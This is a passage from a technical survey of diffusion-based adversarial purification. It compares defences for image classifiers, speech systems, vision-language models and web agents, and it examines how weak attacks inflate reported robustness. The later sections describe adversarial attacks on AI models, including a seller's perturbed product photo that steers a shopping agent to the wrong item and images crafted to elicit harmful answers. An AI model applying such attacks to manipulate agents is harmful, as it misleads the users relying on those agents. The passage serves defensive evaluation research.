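For the same reason, the 3.13% does not correct the earlier scores as 46.84% corrected 70.64%. The 46.84% and 70.64% are both upper bounds on the same quantity, the accuracy that survives every perturbation up to 8/255. The LPIPS limit allows a different set of images, including some that the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids, so DiffPure could have a robust accuracy of 40% under one limit and zero under the other. The low-frequency scores also cannot show that DiffPure is worse than adversarial training,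 because Kassis and colleagues give no clear result for an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier.

A fair comparison also requires that LPIPS keep the changes inconspicuous. Kassis and colleagues call the 0.05 threshold a guarantee, citing earlier work on watermarks and image hashing. They print sample images but did not test this with human viewers. The threshold may not suit CIFAR-10's 32×32 images as well as larger ones. LPIPS is also a neural network, so an attack that optimises against it could find images that score as similar but look different to people.

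Even so, the result is relevant to one of the main claims for purification, that it resists unseen types of attack. Nie and colleagues presented this as DiffPure's clearest advantage over adversarial training, and in their tests DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, which also has no norm limit. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv with exact gradients also defeats purifiers under a majority vote. They do not count it as a practical attack on ImageNet because it visibly distorted the photographs, but on CIFAR-10 the distortion was hard to notice.

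## Modified purifiers: guidance, repetition and retraining

Researchers have tried to improve DiffPure by steering the denoising, by repeating it, and by retraining the diffusion model on attacked images. Most of these changes have higher reported robust accuracy, but the attacks used to measure it differ greatly in strength. Plain DiffPure keeps 46% to 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has good gradients and the defender purifies once. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured a similar 45.69% with their own checkpointed attack. A modified purifier has to beat this range under an equally strong attack to count as an improvement.

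### Guidance towards the input

Denoising sometimes turns an image into a plausible picture of the wrong class. Guidance is a way to prevent this by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising. GDMP, a guided purifier from 2022, uses a distance $D$ between the current image $x_k$ and the input $x$. If $F_k$ is the ordinary reverse step, a guided step has the simplified form

$$x_{k-1} = F_k(x_k) - \lambda_k\,\nabla_{x_k} D(x_k, x),$$

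where $\lambda_k$ sets the strength of the pull. When $D$ is the squared distance, the extra term equals $2\lambda_k(x - x_k)$, so every step moves the image a little way back towards the input. If the input is an adversarial example, every step also brings back some of the perturbation.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 without guidance and with two kinds of guidance, one based on squared distance and the other on the similarity measure SSIM. The PGD attack used surrogate gradients and EOT. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

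| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared distance | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance helps preserve clean images, as its designers intended, but the versions that preserve them best are also the easiest to attack. Tests with BPDA don't reveal this tradeoff at all, so a designer who relied on them would have chosen SSIM guidance for its clean accuracy, even though it is the weakest of the three purifiers.

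Liu and colleagues found that guidance had almost no effect. GDMP scored 40.82% without guidance, 40.97% with the squared distance and 38.18% with SSIM. Their guidance may have been weaker than Lee and Kim's, since it raised clean accuracy by less than one point, compared with six. Their attack may also have missed part of the gradient. Two other groups agree with Lee and Kim that guided purification is weak. Li and colleagues measured 22.07%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53%.

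Guidance can also come from the classifier. COUP, a purifier from 2024, steers the image towards regions where the classifier is confident. It scored 50.78% in Liu and colleagues' test, five points below plain DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the attack has already misled the classifier, the classifier's guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class.

### The second gradient path

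In plain DiffPure, the input affects the result only through the noised image $x_K$ at the start of denoising. Guidance adds a second route, because the input enters the calculation again at every step. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_k$. The full gradient is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;g_K \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \left(\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial x_k\,\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} g_{k-1}.$$

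Checkpointing code for DiffPure computes the first term. The sum is new, and it contains second derivatives because the guidance term is itself a gradient. Automatic differentiation software normally discards the information needed to differentiate a gradient again, so an attacker has to set it to keep that information. Otherwise, the code will treat the guidance as a constant and omit the sum without raising an error.

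For the squared distance, the second derivative is $-2$ times the identity matrix, and the sum becomes $2\sum_k \lambda_k\, g_{k-1}$. The attacker therefore has a direct gradient path to every denoising step, including the last few, where the gradient passes through hardly any layers of the diffusion network. This makes a guided purifier easier to attack than an unguided one, provided the attacker uses this path.

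MimicDiffusion shows how much a missing gradient path can matter. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, on the theory that a picture generated from scratch cannot inherit a perturbation. Because $x_K$ contains nothing of the input, the first term of the formula is zero and the sum is the entire gradient. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation did not compute second-order derivatives, so the attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. That evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images.

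Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and ran AutoAttack with 128 gradient samples per update. MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73%, or seven images out of 256, when a single failure counted against an image. Majority voting tolerates occasional failures, so stricter scoring cannot explain the 67-point fall to 25.78%. With a larger classifier, MimicDiffusion scored 27.73% by majority vote, whereas DiffPure kept 39.45% with a vote over only ten purifications. MimicDiffusion's guidance reintroduced the perturbation even though the image was generated from noise.

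### Repeating the purification

A purifier can also run several times in a row, adding noise and removing it in each round. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy rose with the number of rounds while clean accuracy fell. They then varied the amount of noise between rounds and found that starting with less noise helped. Their final schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four with 30 diffusion steps, two with 50 and two with 125. They combine the classifier's outputs over ten such runs.

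Under PGD with EOT, this schedule scored 55.82%, nine points above their result for DiffPure. The gain was 5.75 points with a larger classifier and 3.4 points on ImageNet. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy rose from 34.30% to 49.65%. Combining ten runs probably contributed little to these gains. Lee and Kim found that it improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same, and in Du and colleagues' test, averaging 50 purifications lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy slightly, from 45.69% to 42.75%.

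The schedule also adds about four times as much noise variance in total as DiffPure does. A single round of 200 steps adds a similar amount, and a version of it that denoised in five large steps scored 50.43%. Spreading the noise over several rounds may therefore help even when the total is similar, although the two purifiers also differ in other ways.

Lee and Kim's attack was weaker against this eight-round purifier than against plain DiffPure. The eight rounds take 470 reverse steps, but their GPU had enough memory to compute the gradient through only 20. An attack that imitated all eight rounds therefore had two or three steps for each, a much coarser approximation than using 20 steps for DiffPure's 100. Checkpointing would remove the memory limit, but the attack would need nearly five times as much computation as one on DiffPure. The nine-point gain is an upper estimate until someone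 runs that test.

*LoRID* takes repetition further, with 10 to 40 short rounds. One version tested on CIFAR-10 has 24 rounds of 20 steps. On the usual schedule, the noise in each round has a standard deviation of about 0.08, barely more than the 0.06 by which the attacker may change each colour value. The argument for short rounds is a bound on how far the purified image ends up from the clean one. For $L$ rounds of $t/L$ steps and a perturbation $\delta$, the bound is

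$$L \cdot \Big(\mathrm{MMSE}_{t/L} + e_{t/L}\Big) + \|\delta\|,$$

where $\mathrm{MMSE}_{t/L}$ is the error that even a perfect denoiser would make after $t/L$ steps of noise, and $e_{t/L}$ is the extra error of the real one.

The bound is lower for many short rounds, mostly because they add less noise. The paper's example uses Gaussian data, for which the error of a perfect denoiser equals the variance of the added noise. One round of 100 steps gives 0.10, while ten rounds of ten steps give a total of 0.02, since the first steps of the schedule add very little noise. About 54 rounds of ten steps would add as much noise as one round of 100, and the bound would then be no better. Like the distance bound for DiffPure, this bound also contains $\|\delta\|$ in full, so it limits the damage the purifier does but doesn't account for how much of the attack it removes.

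LoRID's results are hard to compare with those of other purifiers because the attacks differ. With a WideResNet-28-10, LoRID reached 59.14% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with exact gradients and 20 samples per update, although the paper's summary table gives 54.14% for the same classifier. The paper compares the higher figure with 46.88% for DiffPure, which was measured under DiffAttack, a stronger attack. Under standard AutoAttack, DiffPure scored 63.60% in Lee and Kim's tests. Some or all of LoRID's 12-point advantage could therefore come from the weaker attack. Its clean accuracy, 84.20%, is also about five points lower than DiffPure's.

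A second claim in the paper, a 23-point lead over adversarial training, depends on an unequal test. LoRID scored 88.39% against an attacker who did not know about the purifier, whereas the adversarially trained network scored 65.24% against an attacker who knew everything about that network. The paper's tests of Tucker decomposition, which compresses the image before purification, also used an attacker who ignored the purifier. In those tests, the compression raised accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04% at a perturbation limit of 32/255 and made no useful difference at 8/255.

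### NADD: more noise and a corrected path

Nguyen and colleagues went in the opposite direction with NADD, which adds far more noise than DiffPure and then corrects the denoising so that the picture survives. The noise has a standard deviation of 16 on a scale where colours run from −1 to 1. By itself that would wipe out the image. The purifier therefore picks a target $\bar{x}$ at a small random distance from the input, in a random direction, and mixes a step towards it into each denoising step:

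$$x_{i} = x_{i+1} + (1-w_i)\,d_i + w_i\,(\bar{x} - x_{i+1}).$$

Here $d_i$ is the ordinary denoising step and $w_i$ is a weight that shrinks as the noise level falls. Below a noise level of about 0.6, the correction stops and only denoising continues. Nguyen and colleagues describe the target as lying in a ring around the input, close enough to preserve the object but far enough not to restore the perturbation.

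The ring probably does little against the attack. Its best outer radius was between 0.4 and 1.0, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has a length of at least 1.74. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the target still contains almost all of the perturbation. NADD's theorem has a related gap, since it shows that the corrected image stays near the input, which may be the attacked image.

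Stopping the correction early looks more important. When Nguyen and colleagues let it run to the end, the purifier rebuilt the perturbation and so robust accuracy was close to zero, which confirms their diagnosis of GDMP. If the correction cancels most of what happens at high noise levels, the useful purification takes place below a noise level of 0.6. DiffPure's noise is about 0.34 on the same scale, so NADD may effectively use less than twice as much noise as DiffPure, rather than almost 50 times as much.

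NADD scored 59.52% on CIFAR-10 under the attack Lee and Kim recommend, PGD with 200 updates and 20 gradient samples. NADD needs so few steps that Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients, which made their attack stronger than the one used on the eight-round schedule. NADD still beat that schedule by 3.7 points. The full gradients also make NADD's improvement over DiffPure's 46% to 49% more credible than LoRID's.

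It is less clear that NADD's new techniques produced the improvement, because NADD also uses EDM, a newer diffusion model than DiffPure's. Liu and colleagues put EDM into an otherwise plain purifier and measured 62.50% robust accuracy, compared with 55.96% for DiffPure under the same attack. That attack used only 20 updates and ten samples, and the stronger version usually lowered accuracy by another five to seven points. Plain EDM would then score around 56%, so NADD's noise and correction would add only a few points.

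NADD has a clearer advantage in speed. It purifies an ImageNet photograph in 1.08 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight rounds of purification. Its 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues label the comparison AutoAttack, but the scores they list for other purifiers come from Lee and Kim's PGD attack with 20 updates.

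### Retraining the diffusion model on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only to remove Gaussian noise. Two groups retrained it to remove adversarial perturbations as well, and left the classifier unchanged.

Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), developed by Liu and colleagues, alternates between two steps. The first adds noise to a training image, estimates the clean image in one step, and adjusts a perturbation so that the classifier mislabels the estimate. The second updates the diffusion model to recover the original image despite that perturbation.

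A diffusion model expects Gaussian noise, and raw perturbations do not look Gaussian. Liu and colleagues therefore draw fresh Gaussian numbers and rearrange them to follow the perturbation's ranking: the largest number goes where the perturbation is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on. The result, $\varepsilon_\delta$, keeps the pattern of the attack but has the distribution of ordinary noise. The training image is then

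$$x_t' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\varepsilon + \lambda_t\,\varepsilon_\delta\Big),$$

with $\lambda_t$ at most 0.3, so the adversarial part never exceeds 9% of the noise variance. The rearrangement preserves the model's ability to generate images. The Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images rose from 3.2 to 5.2 with it and to 13.6 without it.

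ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD with 20 updates and ten gradient samples. Under a stronger attack with 200 updates and 20 samples, it still raised accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. That gain of nearly seven points is about three standard errors on 1,024 images. ADDT did not reduce clean accuracy.

A control experiment on the smaller DDPM version showed that the gain came from perturbations aimed at the classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 51.46%. Extra training on clean images left it at 47.27%, and perturbations chosen to maximise pixel error left it at 46.97%. The retrained model also helped classifiers that weren't used in its training. The benefit was smaller on harder data, at about three points on CIFAR-100 and only half a point on ImageNet under the stronger attack (from 35.31% to 35.83%).

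Li and colleagues' Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) changes the path the diffusion model learns. DiffPure relies on a noised attacked image resembling a noised clean one. ADBM instead trains on images in which the perturbation $\delta$ is present in full at the start of denoising and fades away by the end:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon + c_t\,\delta, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{r_t}{r_{t^*}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

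The ratio $r_t$ grows with the noise level. At $t = t^*$ the coefficient $c_t$ equals $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$, exactly the factor by which noising shrinks the attacked image, and at $t = 0$ it is zero. The network has to predict the noise and the perturbation together, by minimising the average of

$$\Big\|\,\varepsilon + \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\delta - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\Big\|^2.$$

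If the retrained model predicted both perfectly, subtracting the prediction would leave the clean image. Li and colleagues prove that the purified image approaches the original as this loss approaches zero. In practice the loss cannot reach zero, because many different clean images could produce the same noisy one. Retraining takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original model.

The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack on the classifier. Li and colleagues draw the noise and the time step once per training update and keep them fixed during the attack, since changing them would weaken it. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when they let them vary or attacked the diffusion model without the classifier.

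Li and colleagues obtained their 45.83% for DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim's surrogate had given 51.13% on the same architecture, so exact gradients lowered the score by about five points. Li and colleagues then compared ADBM with DiffPure, using five deterministic steps for each. ADBM scored 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%, with error bars of about two points.

Most of that lead comes from the choice of sampler for DiffPure. ADBM is less than two points ahead of the original 100-step random version, which scored 45.83%. But with a single denoising step, ADBM still scored 45.7%, roughly matching DiffPure's robustness with about a hundredth of the network calls. That saving may matter more to an operator than two points of accuracy. Plain DiffPure with one deterministic step was not far behind, at 43.0%.

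### Optimising the image directly

Some purifiers replace the reverse process with a search. They treat the clean image as an unknown and adjust the input by gradient descent until the diffusion model finds it plausible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine the model's guesses at several noise levels. A guess made at a high noise level, $u_c$, is blurry but less affected by the attack, while one made at a low level, $u_f$, keeps detail along with some of the perturbation. With two levels, each update moves the image towards

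$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

A value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 blends the two guesses, and a larger value exaggerates the detail that the fine guess adds. Wesego and Rooshenas found that moderate values worked best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and larger values against $\ell_2$ attacks.

Such purifiers are hard to evaluate for the same reason as guided ones. Each update is a gradient step, so an attacker needs second-order derivatives. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that leaving these out can severely inflate measured robustness. They also cite recent work as showing that this kind of optimisation resists adaptive attacks better than standard diffusion purification. But under Li and colleagues' attack, an earlier method of this type, ScoreOpt, kept only 13.28% accuracy. A purifier that runs repeated Langevin sampling on top of DiffPure kept 43.75%, about the same as DiffPure alone.

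*PurSAMERE*, the deterministic purifier whose attacker knows the random seed, has an average robust accuracy of 66.23% over $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The white-box attack used 20 BPDA updates, and Wang and colleagues found BPDA poorly suited to diffusion purifiers, so the figure is weak evidence of how robust PurSAMERE would be to an attack using real gradients.

Newer evaluations have begun to use exact gradients routinely. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports tests with full-gradient AutoAttack on 512 images from each of four datasets. The paper cites Li and colleagues' finding that PGD with EOT is more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers, but uses AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training. This makes the comparison look uniform, but it probably favours the purifier.

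### Reported scores and re-tests

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, except for PurSAMERE, whose score is an average over three types of limit. Lee and Kim measured the first GDMP score under BPDA.

| Defence | First score | Attack used | Independent re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 45.69 to 48.93 |
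| GDMP | 75.59 | BPDA with EOT | 19.53 to 24.06 in three tests, 40.97 in a fourth |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67 | adaptive attack without guidance gradients | 25.78 by vote, 2.73 worst of 128 |
| Eight-round schedule | 55.82 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | none known |
| LoRID | 59.14 | AutoAttack with EOT, exact gradients | none known |
| NADD | 59.52 | PGD with EOT, full gradients | none known |
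| DiffPure with ADDT | 55.76 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | none known |
| ADBM | 47.7 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | none known |
| PurSAMERE | 66.23 | BPDA | none known |

Each of the two highest initial scores fell sharply when another group attacked the defence with better gradients. Among the defences that have not been re-tested, those attacked with exact gradients and the stronger PGD attack scored between 48% and 60%. The only other score above 60% was measured with BPDA.

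Du and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern extends beyond diffusion models. They attacked an energy-based purifier by computing the gradient through the full Langevin chain, and its accuracy fell to 7.84%. Hill and colleagues had reported 54.90% for a purifier of the same type, which they tested with BPDA.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared purifiers with adversarially trained networks under three types of limit on how much an attack could change an image. One limit used the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. They attacked the purifiers using PGD with exact gradients and EOT, and the trained networks, which are deterministic, using AutoAttack, so each defence was tested with an attack suited to it. The table gives accuracies in per cent with a WideResNet-70-16.

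| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM, five steps | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The adversarially trained network leads ADBM by 23 points against the $\ell_\infty$ attack it trained on and has slightly higher clean accuracy, but it trails by 34 to 41 points against the other two attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to adversarial training, because all the networks had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and a developer who expected several kinds could include them in training. It still supports the main argument for purification, which is that purification does not depend on guessing the attack in advance. ADBM also trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, yet it improved under all three limits.

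The best network in the table gets much of its strength from training on about 50 million images generated by diffusion models. For a known $\ell_\infty$ limit, diffusion models have so far been more useful as a source of training data than as purifiers.

One result nearly closes the gap. Liu and colleagues measured 69.63% robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ limit with EDM, ADDT and a WideResNet-70-16, but they used the lighter attack of 20 updates and ten samples. If the stronger attack lowered this purifier's accuracy by about six points, as it did for DiffPure with ADDT, the result would be around 63%.

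Nguyen and colleagues claim that NADD sets a record on ImageNet, beating adversarial training as well as other purifiers. NADD scored 44.23%, while the best adversarially trained network they list scored 39.11%. But they list only four such networks, and here too it is unclear which attack they used.

### Purifying for an adversarially trained classifier

Nie and colleagues reported a gain from combining the two defences, but under Lee and Kim's exact gradients the combination produced a loss, from 69.03% to 58.24% for one classifier.

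When Lee and Kim added more noise by doubling the diffusion time from 100 to 200 steps, the ordinary classifier's accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43%, while that of the two adversarially trained classifiers fell further, to 52.97% and 51.52%. All three were then within three points of each other. At that noise level, the purifier largely determines the accuracy, and the classifier's adversarial training no longer makes much difference.

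## Purifying inputs to speech systems, vision-language models and web agents

Researchers have also placed diffusion purifiers in front of speech systems, vision-language models and web agents, but most of their tests were weaker than the recent ones on image classifiers. Often the attacker did not know about the purifier, or knew but used BPDA, which usually makes diffusion purifiers look more robust than they are. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a November 2026 study, is the main exception because it tested purifiers for web agents against attacks that used exact gradients.

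### Spoken commands

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which protects a classifier of short spoken commands. AudioPure adds noise to the raw waveform, then removes the noise with a diffusion model for sound, using only three of the model's 200 steps. It then converts the result into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and passes that to the classifier. DiffPure's reverse SDE left too much noise in the recordings, so Wu and colleagues changed the SDE's noise settings to match the audio model's.

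The AudioPure tests used recordings of the digits zero to nine. The attacker knew about the purifier and ran PGD with up to 100 updates, using gradients from the adjoint method. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 100 updates. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs.

| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 0.002 | $\ell_2$, 0.253 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
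| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99 | 71 | 49 | not reported |

The last row shows a version that purifies the spectrogram as an image instead. It did much worse under attack, so a method designed for images does not necessarily work well on sound.

The 84% is probably too high, since the adjoint method inflated scores in Lee and Kim's tests on images. PGD also did far more damage than FAKEBOB to the undefended classifier, but the two were almost equally effective against AudioPure, which is suspicious because an attacker with good gradients should have a clearer advantage. Averaging the gradient over more runs made little difference, but averaging cannot correct a gradient that is wrong in every run. With only three reverse steps, ordinary backpropagation would probably fit in memory,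 so testing with exact gradients should take little compute.

The best amount of noise depended on the size of the attack. Under a short attack of ten updates, one diffusion step kept accuracy at 94% when the limit on the perturbation was 0.002, but accuracy fell to 0% at 0.016. Five steps kept 84% at the smaller limit and 69% at the larger one. On a second dataset, with four keywords and recordings of varying length, AudioPure had 91% accuracy on clean recordings and 61% under a ten-update attack. That test set contained only 100 recordings.

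### Speaker verification and deepfake detection

A speaker verification system compares a new recording with an earlier one and decides whether the same person is speaking. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, used AudioPure to test whether purification's benefit comes mainly from adding noise or from removing it. An attack raised one system's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05% in about a tenth of the computing time. With three steps, the rate was slightly higher with denoising (7.00%) than without it (5.95%).

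Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the added noise, and they built a purifier that predicts helpful noise and skips the denoising. However, the attacker in this comparison did not know about AudioPure. Random noise easily disrupts a perturbation tuned to an undefended system, but an attacker who expects the noise can choose a perturbation that survives it. When Liu and Wei measured purification on images, nearly all of the reduction in perturbation size came from the denoising. AudioPure's denoiser may also have suited these recordings poorly, since Wu and colleagues had used it on single spoken digits and these were ordinary speech from online videos.

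Detectors of fake speech are harder to protect because the traces of synthesis they rely on can be as faint as the attacker's changes, and a purifier may remove both. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) therefore purifies each recording lightly at first and applies strong purification only if this shifts the detector's score by a large amount.

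Kayhan and Yan add the equal error rates on clean and attacked recordings, so a lower total is better. For two detectors, the totals were 5.61% and 5.18% against attackers who did not know about the purifier, and 25.00% and 14.17% against an attacker who did. That attacker used BPDA with eight samples per update, and the test covered 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings.

Rounding the waveform to fewer levels did better than the purifier on the first detector, with a total of 20.00%. On the second, the purifier beat the best simple method by less than two percentage points, or about two recordings. BPDA probably favours the purifier in this comparison, since this attack works better against simple methods such as rounding than against diffusion models.

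### Vision-language models

A vision-language model describes images or answers questions about them. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a language model uses to write its answer. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed DiffCAP, which leaves the vision-language model unchanged and chooses a noise level for each image. It adds noise in small steps and computes the embedding after each step. When two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The idea is that an attacked image has an unstable embedding, so a stable one suggests that the attack has lost its effect.

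Fu and colleagues prove that adding enough noise restores the original label, but DiffCAP adds far too little for the theorem to cover their tests. At $t^* = 0.075$, more noise than DiffCAP normally uses, the theorem covers only perturbations up to an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.8, even if the model correctly labels 99.9% of clean images after noise is added. Changing every colour value of a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives a length of about 12.

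The tests of DiffCAP covered captioning, question answering and classification. Captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. An attack at 4/255 reduced the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, from 115.5 to 3.1. DiffPure restored it to 105.0 and DiffCAP to 116.9. Purification did more harm when the model had to read text in photographs, where accuracy on clean images fell from 37.1% to 28.3% with DiffCAP and to 20.9% with DiffPure. Images designed to make a model answer harmful requests raised the number of harmful answers from 16 to 24 out of 40, and DiffCAP lowered it to 14.

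The attackers in these tests did not know about DiffCAP. In a separate test, they had full knowledge of it and a higher perturbation limit of 8/255, but they used BPDA with only 50 updates and at most three gradient samples. This test covered 100 images per dataset. The largest fall in a caption score was from 63.9, the undefended model's score on clean images, to 50.6. In four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the attack was less effective when it averaged over three samples than when it used one, which suggests that it was far from its best. The results are therefore weak evidence of how DiffCAP would fare against an attack using exact gradients.

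Other purifiers for these models have even less evidence behind them. *CoDefend* (2025) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion on pairs of attacked and clean images. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), no published adaptive attack has broken *CoDefend* or the two main diffusion purifiers for text. This may reflect a lack of serious attempts, since the survey describes attacking text purifiers as an unaddressed problem.

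### A seller attacks a shopping agent

The web-agent study tests an agent that runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent sees a shop page with five products and has to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker is a content provider, such as a seller, who controls the photo of one wrong product and wants the agent to choose that product. Because anyone can download the model, the attacker can use its gradients to prepare the photo.

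The seller may change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. People can see such changes, but two annotators identified the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones. The researchers built some perturbations to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process uploaded photos. They prepared eight perturbations per page and scored each defence on the most damaging one. Without a defence, the agent chose the seller's product on 43 of 60 pages.

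The pages are also larger than the images a purifier normally handles, measuring 960×540 pixels when the diffusion model works at 256×256. Shrinking the whole input to fit lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points on shop pages and 35.7 points on photographs containing text. The researchers therefore cut each input into overlapping tiles, purified them at full resolution and blended them back together, which reduced the losses to 3.0 and 4.0 points. The 4.0-point loss was measured with a vote over 20 purifications. With a single purification, accuracy on the text photographs fell by 10.8 points on average.

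The study compared several ways of setting the noise level. DC-4, a four-step version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, uses $t^* = 0.4$ in the regions that receive most of the model's attention and 0.2 elsewhere. DC-4⁺ raises the lower value to 0.3. SSNI and DiffCAP set the level according to the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent on shop pages, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The loss of clean accuracy is based on 200 pages, and the other scores are based on the number of pages in the last column.

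| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 60 |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 60 |
| Fixed $t^* = 0.2$ | 4.0 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 60 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 60 |
| Gaussian noise only | 3.4 | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 60 |
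| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 20 |

### When the attacker does not know the defence

DC-4's lead over JPEG is too large to be due to chance, and it held up in larger tests. On 273 further pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the best simple method that lost a similar amount of accuracy on clean pages. Gaussian noise alone was no better than JPEG on the original pages, unlike in the speaker verification test, so the denoising clearly matters here.

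Choosing the noise level from the input did not help. On all 60 pages, SSNI kept 56.7% (43.3–68.3), whereas a fixed level with the same loss of clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI is supposed to add more noise when an image looks attacked, but its estimate barely changed when the researchers added smooth perturbations to the photo, apparently because the estimator doesn't distinguish smooth colour changes from natural variation. DC-4's attention mask made little difference either. Without it, accuracy was 84.2%, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

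### When the attacker knows the defence

The informed attacker used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the tiles and every denoising step, and needed BPDA only for JPEG. DC-4 lost 30 points and JPEG lost almost 32, though JPEG started from a much lower accuracy. DC-4 still classified more than half the pages correctly, despite the large perturbation. At $t^* = 0.2$, the standard deviation of the noise is only about 1.4 times the largest permitted change to a colour value, compared with more than five times in DiffPure's main CIFAR-10 test.

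These scores are still upper bounds on robustness, and the attack was short. It made 60 updates with two noise draws each, or 120 purifications per perturbation, whereas Lee and Kim's PGD attack on DiffPure used 4,000 per image. On 20 pages, the researchers extended the attack to 180 updates and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4 and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed noise level. But the starting values are at least 40 points above those in the table, so this check probably used easier pages or fewer perturbations per page. It does not show that 57.5% is close to DC-4's true robustness.

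Another check varied the perturbation size on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The rise from 70% to 75% could be a sign of obfuscated gradients, but it amounts to only half a page, so the sample is too small to tell.

DC-4⁺ has the best score under the informed attack, 23 points above DC-4, but loses about two more points of clean accuracy. Without a fixed-noise attack, it is unclear whether the extra noise removes more of the perturbation or only makes the gradient harder to estimate from two draws. The samples for SSNI and DiffCAP are too small to show much more than that both are weak. With 20 pages, each page is worth five points, and DiffCAP's 10.0% is two pages.

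The scores are also based on one decision per page, with DC-4 averaging the model's outputs over four purifications. But a seller's photo stays online, and each visit by an agent gives the attack another chance to succeed because the purifier adds fresh noise.

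## The same noise with a proof: denoised smoothing

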